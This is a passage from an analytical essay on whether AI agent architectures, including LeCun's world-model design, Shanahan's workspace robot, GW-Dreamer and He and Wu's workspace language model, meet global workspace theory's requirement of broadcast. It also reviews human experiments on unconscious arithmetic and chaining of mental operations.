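When the world model fills in something perception missed, such as the half of the cup hidden behind a jug, it can update the short-term memory with its estimate. LeCun does not describe sending that estimate back to the encoder, though perception can correct the world model. In Mode-1, the quick way of acting, the world model can predict the next state and then adjust itself to match perception's next estimate.

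A prediction can still influence perception indirectly, through action. If the robot predicts a spill and turns more gently, its camera records a different scene. But any machine whose actions affect what it senses has this route, even a thermostat, so it can't be what workspace theorists mean by a return path.

The prediction could also reach perception indirectly, through the configurator. If the configurator received the prediction that the cup will tip, it could set perception to follow the rim more closely. That would be useful, but perception would have received only a setting, not the prediction itself, and the same setting might be right for checking whether the rim was chipped.

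LeCun leaves open whether the configurator receives predictions, though one passage hints that they influence it. The planner draws the latent variables from a distribution that the configurator, among other components, could set. LeCun adds that using previous predictions to set this distribution would favour good sequences of states. Whichever component sets it would then need some information about those predictions.

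Dawid and LeCun describe the configurator as configuring all the other modules, and LeCun writes that it can "route signals". A designer might use this ability to connect the world model to perception. However, the only routing LeCun describes in any detail happens inside the world model, where it moves parts of an image representation from one position to another between frames.

### Returned gradients and stored values

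The actor, the cost module and the memory all send signals that can change the next prediction. The actor sends a new action, which contains none of the previous prediction. The cost module sends a gradient, which is easier to mistake for a returned state because it can contain as many numbers as the state does.

This gradient, like those the actor receives, contains information only about what affects the cost. Suppose a predicted state consists of three numbers: the lean of the cup (10 degrees) and the distances to the cat and the fridge. If the cost is the square of the lean, its gradient with respect to the state is (20, 0, 0), whatever the two distances are.

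With some cost formulas, the gradient carries more information about the prediction. In DINO-WM, the gradient of the cost with respect to the last predicted state, s[T], is 2(s[T] − g), where g is the goal state. A module that also had g could halve this gradient and add g to recover s[T]. But the gradient goes first to the world model, which already has s[T]. Backpropagating it to perception multiplies it by the world model's derivatives at every step. Perception could not undo this without those derivatives, and perhaps not even with them. DINO-WM's encoder is frozen, so it doesn't use a gradient anyway.

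LeCun says that gradients can travel back through perception, the actor and the world model for "planning, reasoning, and learning". But only the actions change in his planning steps, so the gradient that reaches perception presumably trains the encoder. Training could improve how perception represents cups in general, but it would not give perception the prediction that this cup is about to tip.

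Short-term memory comes closer to returning a state. In LeCun's sketch of an editable memory, the simplest rule for updating an entry is v ← c r + (1 − c) v, where v is the stored value, r is the new value, and c measures how well the new value's address matches the entry. If the cup's entry holds a lean of 0 degrees and the world model writes 10 with c at 0.7, the memory stores 7. A query that matches only this entry then returns 7, which the world model never predicted. The reply is still information about the cup, so it is the best candidate for returned content in the design, but it goes only to the module that sent the query.

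### Could two more connections be enough?

To satisfy GWT-3 literally, the designers would connect the world model to perception and the configurator, send predicted states to the whole actor instead of only its policy module, and have the memory store the selected prediction. LeCun already suggests that the configurator could feed extra inputs to the later layers of the encoder, and a predicted state could enter by the same route.

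The connections would be easy to add, but training the encoder to use them would be harder. If the encoder treated the predicted state "the cup has tipped" as evidence about the present, it might encode a spill that had not happened. It would need some way to distinguish imagined states from observed ones, such as a label on the incoming vector.

GWT-3 sets no minimum number of modules, so an agent with six could meet it. But the reasoning behind the fire-alarm comparison is weaker for such an agent, because its designers can work out fairly well in advance which modules need a prediction. Their two extra connections might be useful without giving the robot the flexible cooperation among many processes that the theory was meant to explain.

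The share of modules reached also depends on how finely one divides the cost module. During the search, two of the six modules certainly read the prediction. If the cost has 20 terms and each counts as a module, 21 of 25 modules read it. The share rises from a third to 84% with no new connections, and perception still doesn't receive the prediction. It seems more informative to ask which kinds of work go on without the prediction than what fraction of modules receive it.

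### A workspace that imagines

A designer can also route predictions through a workspace from the start. Murray Shanahan (2006) built a robot controller this way in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*. The controller combines Baars's theory with the hypothesis that thinking is an internal simulation of acting and perceiving.

The controller has two loops. In the outer one, the camera image goes to three motor areas, each of which may recommend an action. Every recommendation has a salience, a number that measures its priority. A component modelled on the basal ganglia, brain structures involved in choosing actions, picks the action with the highest salience but blocks it until its salience passes a threshold. This leaves time for the inner loop to simulate the action:

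1. The workspace takes in the current image and sends it to three association areas.
2. Each association area passes the image to a partner area. The partner areas have learned which image should follow if the robot carries out a recommended action.
3. The partner areas' predictions compete, and the basal ganglia component selects between them.
4. The winning prediction replaces the old image in the workspace, which sends it to the three association areas. The cycle can then repeat from this imagined view.
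5. A component modelled on the amygdala responds to the workspace's content and raises or lowers the salience of the action under consideration.

Together, the partner areas do much the same job as LeCun's world model, but here a prediction must win a competition before the workspace distributes it. It then returns through the association areas to the areas that produced it. Those areas get back an image in the form they process, so this is a returned state.

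Shanahan implemented the circuit with almost 40,000 simulated neurons and more than 3 million connections. It controlled a simulated two-wheeled robot with a 64-by-64-pixel camera. The robot faced a green cylinder, with a red cylinder out of view to its right and a blue one out of view to its left. A training script had already conditioned the controller to favour turning right when it saw green. The script had also conditioned it to associate a right turn with seeing red, which activated "punish" neurons, and a left turn with seeing blue, which activated "reward" neurons.

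In the run Shanahan reports, the workspace broadcast the green image at cycle 7 and held the predicted red image by cycle 8. The punish neurons became active, the salience of turning right fell, and at cycle 13 turning left became the selected action. The controller then reloaded the green image and started a second simulation. By cycle 20 the workspace held the blue image, and the reward neurons raised the salience of turning left. The robot turned left at cycle 23, about 17 seconds after the green cylinder came into view. Without the inner loop, it would have turned right immediately.

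This was one illustrative run, and Shanahan gives no success rate or comparison with a controller without a workspace. A direct connection from the predicting areas to the punish and reward neurons might have been enough to make the robot turn left. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can plan through a workspace, but not whether the workspace improved the planning.

Shanahan's workspace also has a disadvantage for search, because it holds only one image at a time. Shanahan acknowledges that the system ignores much of the space of possible plans and can backtrack only crudely. If V-JEPA 2-AC sent its predictions through a workspace like this, it would need 8,000 successive broadcasts for each movement of the arm. A hybrid could do most of the search outside the workspace and send in only the few predictions that needed wider attention.

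Shanahan describes a broadcast as going "back out to the entire set of specialists", but the workspace in the circuit doesn't reach every component. It supplies the association areas and the amygdala component, while the motor areas read a visual buffer instead. Shanahan describes no connection that returns the workspace's images to the visual system. Perception supplies the green image but never receives the predicted red or blue one, which is the same gap as in LeCun's design.

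Even the association areas don't always take up what the workspace sends. Each area settles into a learned pattern if the broadcast is close enough to one, and otherwise goes quiet. The connections reached all three areas, but the content did not have the same effect in each. When Shanahan compared their activity with the workspace's over time, the three did not all match it at once.

Shanahan puts words such as "conscious" in quotation marks when applying them to this robot, because its surroundings and behaviour are so limited. He suggests that such words might be harder to resist for a humanoid robot in a natural environment if its controller had 100,000 cortical regions instead of six (the three association areas and their partners). The two robots differ in more than the number of regions, so the remark doesn't imply that a six-part broadcast is impossible or that a broadcast becomes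 global at some particular number.

### Dreaming in ten numbers

The closest published combination of a learned world model and a workspace is GW-Dreamer, an agent presented in *Multimodal Dreaming* (Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen, 2025). Like Dreamer, it learns from imagined futures, but its world model predicts the contents of a workspace.

The task is to move a coloured shape to the centre of a small image and turn it until it points up. The agent can shift the shape by one pixel in four directions or rotate it slightly either way. It receives two kinds of input, a 32-by-32-pixel image and a list of attributes such as the shape's position, size and colour. Separate encoders turn these into vectors of ten numbers each, z_v for the image and z_a for the attributes. The workspace combines them:

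z = tanh(α_v z_v + α_a z_a), with α_v + α_a = 1

The weights α_v and α_a set how much each input contributes to z, and the tanh function keeps every number in z between −1 and 1. One decoder turns z back into the internal code for images, and another turns it back into the code for attributes. The researchers trained the encoders and decoders with what they call a broadcast loss, which penalises errors in recovering either code from z, whatever the weights. Even with all the weight on the attributes, the image decoder could produce a picture of the shape the attributes described.

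They then froze this workspace, set both weights to 0.5, and trained the other components. The world model is a recurrent network with an internal state, h, of 64 numbers. It uses z and an action to predict the next z, the reward, and whether the episode will end. The actor and critic learn from sequences of these predictions.

Maytié and colleagues compared six agents. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learns from real interaction without a world model. The "VAE" agents receive separate codes for images and attributes, which let the researchers separate the benefit of compact codes from that of the workspace. The fourth column shows how many environment steps each agent needed to reach 75% of the highest return any of them achieved.

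| Agent | Input representation | World model | Steps needed | Performance without one kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Images only | No | Just under 1,000,000 | Not applicable |
| VAE-PPO | Separate codes | No | 400,000 | Collapsed |
| GW-PPO | Workspace | No | 200,000 | Stayed above the 75% mark |
| Dreamer | Images and attributes | Yes | About 200,000 | Collapsed |
| VAE-Dreamer | Separate codes | Yes | About 200,000 | Collapsed |
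| GW-Dreamer | Workspace | Yes | 20,000 | Stayed above the 75% mark |

GW-Dreamer learned about ten times faster than either of the other Dreamer agents, but its final return was slightly below the original Dreamer's, and the researchers tested it in only one simple environment. They had also trained the workspace beforehand on randomly sampled observations, so some of the learning came before the 20,000 steps. In the test with a missing input, they moved all the weight in the workspace agents to the remaining input but made no such adjustment to the other agents. The result supports using a representation that either input can supply, but it doesn't isolate any benefit from broadcasting.

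The agent's predictions reach fewer modules than its name suggests. During an imagined sequence, the predicted workspace vector, z, goes only to the world model, which uses it to produce the next step. The actor, the critic and the components that predict the reward and the end of the episode instead read h, the world model's internal state. The weights on the image and the attributes are fixed at 0.5, so the two don't compete for entry to the workspace.

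The decoders could extend this reach by converting a predicted z into the image code or the attribute code, giving each input system a prediction in a form it already uses. The training procedure does not do this, because it stops using the decoders once the workspace is frozen. GW-Dreamer (2025) thus has part of a usable return path, and an engineer could test whether adding the rest improves perception. Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai's earlier definition required a workspace to copy content into all the other modules. GW-Dreamer relies on the representation that this idea inspired, but it does not copy content this way at each imagined step.

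### System M and its switches

LeCun returned to the question of what should coordinate an agent's parts in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, March 2026). The paper divides an agent into three systems and a memory for past episodes. System A learns from observation and includes perception and the world model. System B learns by acting and includes the policy that chooses actions. System M (for meta-control) opens and closes the connections between them.

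Much of System M's proposed work concerns training. It would select the training data and decide when a model should move from one kind of learning to another, which engineers now do. Dupoux and colleagues include both "learning and inference pipelines", so System M would also operate while the agent was using what it had learned. For example, it could switch the agent from a habitual response to planning with the world model when a task became less predictable.

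Their account of imagination gives the clearest example of changing routes. System M would take inputs from memory instead of the sensors and send actions to an internal simulation instead of the motors. It could then start learning from the imagined sequences that succeeded. They compare this with sleep, when the brain blocks most movement and sensory input while memories replay.

These switches could send predicted states from System A to System B and the memory, since the proposed data connections carry internal representations between all three. In LeCun's 2022 design, System B and the memory correspond to the actor and the short-term memory. The actor could benefit because it would no longer depend on gradients and costs during a search. Perception sits inside System A alongside the world model, and it would not clearly benefit, because Dupoux and colleagues do not specify a connection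 that returns a prediction to the encoder. A more detailed version could add one, but they leave a full specification of the possible routes to later work.

System M would receive a small set of signals instead of the predicted state. These include prediction error, uncertainty, the body's energy level and the output of detectors for a few important events, such as an object looming towards the agent. If the cat runs in front of the robot and the prediction error jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, System M could switch on the planner. A falling plate might produce the same 0.9, so System M could not distinguish the two events from the error alone. Dupoux and colleagues do not say that System M is meant to take over the configurator's role, but if it is, the configurator would get a summary instead of the prediction.

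System M also distributes information differently from a broadcast. It would work like a switchboard, connecting the components that the current mode needs and disconnecting the others according to fixed rules. A workspace makes its content available to modules that nobody has singled out in advance. The rules could include a mode that connected everything at once, but Dupoux and colleagues describe no such mode. They mention global workspace architectures as another attempt at flexibility and do not present System M as one. System M might satisfy Arthur Juliani and colleagues' requirement that a workspace interact with a changing set of modules, provided the switchboard and its connections together count as a workspace. GWT-3 would still require the predicted state to be available to perception while the agent plans, and the blueprint does not provide for that.

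## Must broadcast give modules access they did not have before?

System M would connect only the components specified in its rules, but the most demanding reading of broadcast requires that processes with no dedicated connection between them be able to use the same content, in combinations that nobody built in. The cost module is a poor example because the robot's designers connected it to the world model to score predictions. A better example would be a speech module that warned someone about the coffee even though nobody had planned for it to use predictions.

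### What a workspace is for

The founders' definitions of broadcast at most imply that it gives modules new access, but their explanations of why a brain would need a workspace support this more strongly. Dehaene's lecture slides for the Collège de France (2006) list several things the workspace makes possible, starting with exchanges between "processors that do not typically communicate with one another" and including chains of operations. Dehaene and Naccache name "novel combinations of operations" among the tasks that require consciousness, along with holding information for some time and starting an action spontaneously.

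Baars and colleagues add an evolutionary reason. Animals face dangers and opportunities they can't predict, so they benefit from being able to apply many specialised processes to one unclear situation. Evolution could hardly have supplied a separate connection for every such situation.

In 2005, Murray Shanahan and Baars applied the theory to what philosophers call the frame problem, which is how a mind finds the knowledge that matters in a situation without first checking everything it knows. They proposed that a workspace presents the situation to many specialised processes at once, and each can respond if it has something relevant. If coffee is about to spill next to a laptop, no central process has to search through everything the person knows about carpets, cats and electronics. The process that deals with electronics can respond to the broadcast even if it was never connected to spills.

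*Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* (Dehaene, 2009) describes an experiment by Philip Merikle and colleagues that seems to show such a combination. Participants classified a string of characters as green or red just after the word GREEN or RED appeared. People are normally faster when the word matches the colour, but the experimenters made the two differ on 75% of trials. Participants who could see the word learned to expect the other colour and became faster on the mismatched trials. When a mask hid the word, participants never developed this strategy.

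This evidence is weaker than it first appears. In his lecture slides *L’inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, Dehaene (2009) notes that researchers no longer consider an earlier experiment of this type conclusive. Hidden cues can also slightly bias which task people carry out. Dehaene replies that this happened only after participants had practised with visible versions of the cues for hundreds of trials, which is very different from adopting a new strategy quickly.

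### Add two, then compare with five

Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene tested the combination of operations more directly in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009). Participants saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and judged whether the result was larger or smaller than five. Both operations are easy, but the second depends on the result of the first.

Across four experiments, Sackur and Dehaene found that people did the addition and the comparison roughly in order, with some overlap. The comparison seemed to start before the addition had finished, and at first it used the original digit. For the digit 4, the correct answer is "larger" because 4 + 2 = 6, but a comparison that starts too early uses 4 itself and begins to favour "smaller".

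According to Dehaene's slides, the experimenters in one of the experiments flashed 2, 4, 6 or 8, hid it with a mask, and made participants choose an answer even if they felt they were guessing. Participants had to name the digit, add two to it, compare it with five, or add two and then compare the result with five. They could do each of the first three tasks to some extent without seeing the digit, but they performed at chance on the fourth.

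This pattern closely fits the new-access reading. Addition and comparison could each evidently use the hidden digit, so information about it had reached both processes. But the addition process seems to have had no way to pass the sum to the comparison process. In that respect, the masked digit resembles a predicted state under fixed distribution, where several readers receive the same content but have no general way to use each other's results.

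Another possible explanation is that a masked digit gives a weak signal, which gets weaker with each step. Suppose the addition produced a result on the correct side of five 60% of the time, and the comparison then judged that result correctly 60% of the time. The final answer would be right when both steps succeeded or both failed, which is 36% + 16% = 52% of the time. Experimenters could easily mistake 52% for guessing. The addition process would then have passed on its result, but too unreliably for anyone to notice.

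Chaining tasks also slows people down when they can see everything. *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations* (Fan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) compared pairs of tasks in which the second depended on the first with pairs in which it did not. In both experiments, dependence made responses more variable and added a delay beyond the usual one for doing two tasks in succession. This is roughly what we would expect if the first task's result travelled over a general-purpose route instead of a connection built for that pair of tasks, although we can't identify the route from the delay alone.

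*A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) models such a route with simulated neurons and compares the model's speed and accuracy on three chaining tasks with human data. In the model, unselected information has only a brief, local influence. Selected information can stay in the workspace, and the model sends it to whichever processor carries out the next operation. The comparison process can therefore get access to the sum without every processor receiving it.

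### Invisible instructions

If people could combine operations flexibly without awareness, new access would be much less distinctive of a workspace. In 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller reported evidence that they could. Participants were shown a masked instruction, such as "add", and then a masked pair of digits, such as 2 and 3. They then saw a character and had to say whether it was a number or a letter. They recognised a 5 faster if the masked digits added up to 5, but only when the masked instruction was to add.

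Doing this unconsciously would be remarkable. Participants would have had to read the instruction, keep it in memory, apply it to the digits and retain the sum for more than a second. The test of whether they had missed the digits was also weak. They had to pick the right pair from all the possible pairs, which is so difficult that someone who had glimpsed one digit could still fail.

Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, repeated the experiment with three times as many trials per person and a plan reviewers approved in advance. The instruction appeared for 30 milliseconds and the digits for 20, then a mask for 1.2 seconds. After each trial, participants rated how much they had seen. In a separate test afterwards, they chose between two instructions or two pairs of digits. The 126 people in the final sample chose the correct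 instruction 50.3% of the time and the correct digits 50.0% of the time, so they had almost certainly not seen either. The hidden sum did not make them respond faster.

Tal and Mudrik had to test 269 people to get those 126, since many had seen too much or produced too few usable trials. The ratings might also have distracted participants from the main task, so a second experiment with another 126 people left them out and followed the original procedure more closely. Some of these participants could probably see a little, because they chose the correct instruction 58.1% of the time even on trials where they reported seeing nothing. The second experiment still found no effect. Across both experiments, the data were about eight times more likely if hidden instructions had no effect on the use of the digits than if they had one.

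Other claims of unconscious integration have had similar problems. Liad Mudrik and colleagues had earlier reported that people could relate an object to its surroundings without consciously seeing either, but larger studies, one co-authored by Mudrik, failed to find the effect. Critics have challenged a well-known 2012 report of unconscious reading and arithmetic on several grounds. However, Tal and Mudrik also cite studies that still find some unconscious integration, and they consider the debate unresolved.

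Their own result does not show exactly what the participants could not do. They may have failed to add the hidden digits, to apply the instruction to them, or to keep the sum available until the last character appeared. Only the second would clearly be a failure to combine processes in a new way. The third might just reflect how quickly hidden stimuli fade. According to *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes*, their effects usually disappear within about half a second.

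The human evidence makes it more likely than not that flexible combination depends on conscious access. But this evidence comes from a few laboratory tasks, and much of it consists of people failing when the stimuli were very faint.

### An effect or a requirement?

Even if the evidence were much stronger, a defender of the ordinary definition could reply that a broadcast can give modules new access but doesn't have to do so to count as a broadcast. A radio bulletin is still a broadcast even if a listener has already heard the news from a neighbour.

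Many modules in the brain have connections that don't depend on the workspace. In Dehaene's model, specialised processors have their own local and medium-range connections, and the workspace neurons form an additional layer. Baars and colleagues likewise describe a broadcast as causing adaptation in "previously established networks".

In the hidden-number experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, information about the number reached the motor cortex without a broadcast. If the same person sees the number clearly, the workspace, according to the theory, also makes it available to the processes that control the response. If broadcast had to provide new access, the visible number would not count as broadcast to the motor system, because that system could have got the information another way. No workspace theorist draws that conclusion. Similarly, linked processors in the Blums' Conscious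 Turing Machine still receive everything from the stage.

Under the strict demand, whether the workspace counts as broadcasting to a module would also depend on unrelated connections. Suppose an engineer adds a cable from the robot's camera to its speech module. The workspace is unchanged and still sends the speech module the same content, but it would no longer count as broadcasting to that module.

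In another way, the demand is too easy to meet. The cost module can get the predicted state only through its permanent connection, so the connection gives it access it would otherwise lack. The boiler gets the office temperature from the sensor in the same way. To exclude these cases, we must also require that the designers did not build the route for that particular recipient and use.

It seems better, then, to apply the idea to the system as a whole. A workspace should be able to connect some modules that have no direct route to each other, for tasks its designers did not foresee, but not every recipient of every broadcast has to gain new access. This weaker version preserves what the fire alarm and the frame problem have in common. It also makes it relevant how easily a new module in LeCun's architecture could start using the predicted state, which we can't determine from a list of the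 modules that read it now.

### Translation into every format

For a new module, the main obstacle is the format of the state. The parts of DreamerV3 that read the world model's state learn to do so during the agent's own training. A speech module from another laboratory would have its own internal code. If the first number in the robot's state stands for the lean of the cup and the first number in the speech module's code stands for how loudly to speak, a lean of 10 degrees might make the module shout. (In real networks, a single fact is usually spread over many numbers, which makes the mismatch harder to see and to fix.)

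VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, treat this as the central problem in building a workspace. Each of their modules has a latent space, the set of vectors it uses to represent its own subject matter. They add a shared latent space between the modules and train networks to translate each module's vectors into and out of it.

They want most of this training to work without matched examples, because many modules have none. For example, no dataset pairs smells with moments in a video game. Their main method is cycle consistency. If F translates from module A to module B and G translates back, training adjusts both until G(F(x)) is close to the original vector x. They take the idea from machine translation, which benefits from the fact that different languages describe the same world. In both French and Japanese, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are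 close together and the vector for "machine" is further away, so a program can align the two languages partly by how their vectors are arranged.

But a successful round trip doesn't guarantee a correct translation. Suppose F swaps "tipped" and "upright", and G swaps them back. Every round trip returns the original, but the speech module announces a spill whenever the cup is upright. The shape of the two spaces might prevent this, for example if "tipped" lies near "wet" in both. VanRullen and Kanai also recommend adding matched examples wherever they exist, which would be wise when a mistranslation could cause harm.

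A shared format makes it easier to add modules. If LeCun's six modules and a speech module each exchanged content directly with every other, they would need 7 × 6 = 42 translators. With a shared space they would need only 14, one into the space and one out of it for each module. An eighth module would need 14 more translators with direct exchange and two more with the shared space. The designers might also have to adjust the shared space if it had discarded something the new module needed.

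VanRullen and Kanai's account of broadcast supports the reply about effects. They define broadcast as the automatic translation of content into the other modules' formats. The translation goes into a copy inside the workspace and enters the module itself only if that module is currently connected. Later, they discuss combining modules for entirely new tasks as one of the functional advantages of such a system. An agent could therefore broadcast in their sense even when no module did anything new with the content.

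### Addition by counting

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a small system of this kind to add two numbers and give the last digit of the sum. It has an input module that supplies the starting digit, an increment module that adds one, and an output module that gives the answer. A controller called the router receives the number to add and decides which module interacts with the workspace at each step.

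The router does this by setting three gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that always sum to 1. At each time step t, the new content of the workspace, w(t), is a weighted sum:

w(t) = g_in(t) v_in(t) + g_inc(t) v_inc(t) + g_out(t) v_out(t)

Each g is a gate, and each v is the vector a module offers to the workspace. To add 3 to 2, the router should open the input gate so that the workspace holds 2. It should then open the increment gate three times, which changes the value to 3, 4 and then 5, and open the output gate.

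In the first version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen designed all three modules by hand and trained only the router. It learned the correct sequences and reached 100% accuracy. The second version starts from images of handwritten digits, and the researchers trained it in stages:

1. They trained a network to compress each image into 12 numbers, and then froze it.
2. They trained the translators between a ten-number workspace, the compressed images and the digit labels, using matched pairs as well as cycle consistency, and froze those too.
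3. They trained the increment module from scratch on this frozen workspace, while supplying the correct gate settings.
4. They froze the increment module and trained the router to find the settings for itself.

This version was right 90.0% of the time. The third stage matters most for a module that joins a system late. The increment module learned to read and write a format already fixed by other components, which did not need retraining. Its only feedback was whether the final answer was correct.

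The researchers also tested the first version on numbers it had not learned to add. For example, they trained it to add the numbers 1 to 7 and then asked it to add 9, which requires a longer chain than any in its training. They compared it with two standard networks for processing sequences, an LSTM and a Transformer. The workspace model did significantly better in every condition except one, in which the models trained on 1 to 7 had to add 8. It also took longer to reach a confident answer when the number to add was larger, as one would expect if it were counting. The LSTM and the Transformer did not, and seemed to have memorised answers.

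But the comparison gave the workspace model a large advantage. Its hand-designed increment module could already add one, so the router only had to learn how many times to use it. The LSTM and the Transformer had to learn addition from the examples. A fairer test would give them the same increment operation but no workspace. Without that test, the experiment is stronger evidence that reusable parts help than that broadcasting between them does.

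The system also doesn't broadcast to all modules at each step, because the output module receives nothing when the output gate is closed. Nor does the workspace's content affect the router, whose only outside input is the number to add. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest an extension in which the content could influence the gates. The current system can reuse an operation in longer chains than it was trained on, but a learned schedule determines which module receives the content.

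### A speech module for the robot

Suppose the designers finish the coffee-carrying robot with LeCun's six modules, freeze all six, and then add a speech module. Connecting the new module to the world model would almost certainly not be enough by itself for the robot to say that the cup will tip.

But the designers could train a translator between the two modules and leave everything else alone. Maes and colleagues' probes could read a block's position from LeWorldModel's state, which suggests that a translator could work. The increment module in Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's system also suggests this, although that system's workspace held only ten numbers and its world consisted of ten digits.

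The designers could train the translator without examples of predictions. They could film cups standing and tipping, run the film through the robot's encoder, and pair the resulting states with short descriptions. The world model's predictions have the same format as the encoder's states, so a translator trained on observed cups should also be able to read predicted ones, provided the predictions are accurate. The translator would also need a label to distinguish "the cup has tipped" from "the cup will tip", and it should receive only the prediction for the adopted plan.

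So the robot could probably pass if the predicted state contains the lean of the cup. If the encoder had discarded the lean, no translator could recover it, and the speech module would fail because it lacked information rather than a connection.

Passing the test would be only limited evidence of global broadcast. With a suitable converter, someone could also connect a new display to the office temperature sensor. A permanent connection added after training is still a dedicated connection, and the designers chose this one knowing what the speech module was supposed to report.

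Researchers could make the test harder by training the translator on upright cups, tipping jugs and falling books, but never on a tipping cup. If the speech module then warned of a tipping cup the first time one appeared in a prediction, it would be using the state for a combination absent from the translator's training. The module should have no camera of its own during this test, since a camera could supply the answer without the state. Success would be good evidence that the state's format is open to new uses, which is a large part of what the new-access reading requires.

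The other modules would still have no access to information in the speech module. Suppose the person by the table replies, "Don't worry, the lid is on," and the speech module interprets the sentence correctly. The planner should now choose the faster turn. But the cost module reads states from perception and the world model, neither of which is trained to take input from the speech module, so it keeps penalising every prediction in which the cup leans. In a workspace with a shared format, the information about the lid could compete for entry and, if selected, reach the cost module by the same route as any other content. In the frozen robot, the designers would have to build another connection and retrain at least one of the modules they had hoped to leave unchanged.

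## Which measurements would separate broadcast from fixed distribution?

Suppose the designers add the missing connection, so that the speech module can send vectors to the cost module, and the robot then takes the faster turn whenever someone mentions a lid. The cost module may have combined the information about the lid with its own penalty for spills, or the speech module may have computed that a fast turn carries a low penalty and sent that result for the cost module to pass on. The robot would behave the same way in either case, and it would go back to slow turns if an engineer cut the connection.

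In the first robot, the receiving module combines the message with its own knowledge to compute something new. In the second, it relays an answer that another module computed. Workspace theory requires the first behaviour, because it describes specialised processes as using what they receive. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, by Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu, describes four tests that can distinguish the two.

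### Cutting the channel

He and Wu built a small language model (6.9 million parameters) whose modules can exchange information only through a workspace. It answers questions about miniature worlds of four objects, four people and four places. One module stores who holds each object, another stores where each person is, and two more store nothing and only compete for the workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to find the holder in the holder module and then that person's location in the location module. The holder module is the source, and the location module is the receiver because it gives the answer.

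The model computes each piece of its answer in four rounds. In every round each module writes a packet, a vector of 640 numbers, and learned weights determine how much of each packet goes into a mixture:

b = Σ πₑ pₑ

Here pₑ is the packet from module e and πₑ is its share. The shares, including one for an empty packet, add up to 1. Every module receives the mixture b before it next reads its memory.

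The first test turns the workspace off by setting every received mixture to zero. Four trained models had answered 2,006 of 2,048 two-step questions correctly, but with the workspace off they got 488 right. On questions that needed only one module's memory, no model's accuracy fell by more than 2.3 percentage points. The best possible guesser using only the receiver's memory would have got about half of the two-step questions right, but the models got 21–27%. Training had therefore made them depend on the workspace more than the task required. However, we can't tell from the fall in accuracy whether the workspace had been carrying a person's name or the finished answer.

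### A message from another scene

The second test changes the message. In one scene, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu run the model on the first scene but replace the source's packet with the one the source wrote in the second. If the receiver does not use the transplanted packet, the model answers "room". If it relays the second scene's answer, the model answers "kitchen". If it takes "Bill" from the packet and looks Bill up in its own memory, the model gives the hybrid answer, "hospital", which is wrong in both scenes.

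With the transplant, the four models gave the hybrid answer in 97.2% of cases, the second scene's answer in 1.0% and their original answer in 0.7%. Without it, they gave the hybrid answer in 0.4%. Before seeing any output, He and Wu used the facts of the two scenes to select cases in which the three predictions differed. They also tried the test on four small networks they had built either to relay or to recombine, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases.

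The choice of the second scene is crucial because the usual version of this experiment changes only the source's facts. Bill would then be in the hospital in both scenes, and a model that relayed would give the same answer as one that recombined. He and Wu showed this with two models that differed only in their training data. In both, the source could read both stores. For one model, they scrambled the receiver's records during training, so that only the source could work out the answer. Both models then answered at least 511 of 512 new questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. The usual swap changed both models' answers to the second scene's answer every time. In the three-answer version, the model trained with scrambled records relayed in 511 of 512 cases, and the other recombined in all 512.

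Scrambling the receiver's records in only a quarter of the two-step training examples was enough to produce relaying. The four models trained this way each relayed in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. If something similar happened in the robot, a speech module whose own information was occasionally unreliable during training could learn to repeat answers from elsewhere, and its wiring diagram would look the same.

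### Redirected look-ups

A packet can affect a receiver by changing what it looks up in its memory or by changing its internal state directly. The third test separates these routes with two interventions on the receiver's queries, the vectors it uses to search its memory. In the first, He and Wu leave Bill's packet in place but restore the queries the receiver would have sent in the original scene. If the answer goes back to "room", the packet must have worked by changing the look-up. In the second, they leave the original packet in place but install the queries Bill's packet had caused. If the answer becomes "hospital", changing the look-up is enough to produce the effect.

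Each intervention gave the expected output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Random changes of the same size to the queries preserved 93–97% of the transplant's effect, so disturbing the look-up is not enough to undo the effect. The queries also specified a person. When another donor scene gave the football to a third person, Cara, installing the queries caused by that scene's packet produced the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases.

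In LeCun's architecture, this test would suit the world model, which sends queries to the short-term memory. An engineer could transplant a predicted state into the world model's input for the next step and check whether the world model then retrieved different stored information. The cost module computes its score directly from a state, so it has no queries to restore, and the engineer would have to intervene on its internal calculations instead.

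### One packet, three receivers

For the fourth test, He and Wu trained two models in which one source signals to three receivers who holds an object. The receivers store each person's location, colour and access rights, so the same transplanted packet should lead to three different hybrid answers. All three receivers gave the expected hybrid answers in 84% of 1,024 trials, compared with 3% without the transplant, and they never all gave the donor scene's answers in the same trial. Restoring one receiver's queries did not change the other two receivers' answers.

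This experiment is the closest to the robot, because one source supplies three receivers that the designers chose, over connections that stay fixed after training. It shows that different modules can use one message in different ways, which tells us more than counting connections does. However, three well-trained readers with permanent connections from a world model could also pass this test.

A system that looks like a proper workspace can also fail the tests. He and Wu trained two models with four modules, competition for a shared workspace and a broadcast to every module. This time, one module could read all the facts, and the output stage could read the workspace directly. The models correctly answered all 8,192 new questions about short stories in which people moved around and picked things up. When He and Wu replaced the broadcast the modules received with one from another question,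 in all four rounds, none of 2,048 outputs changed. When they set everything the modules received from the workspace to zero, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct, because the module with all the facts had been doing both look-ups itself.

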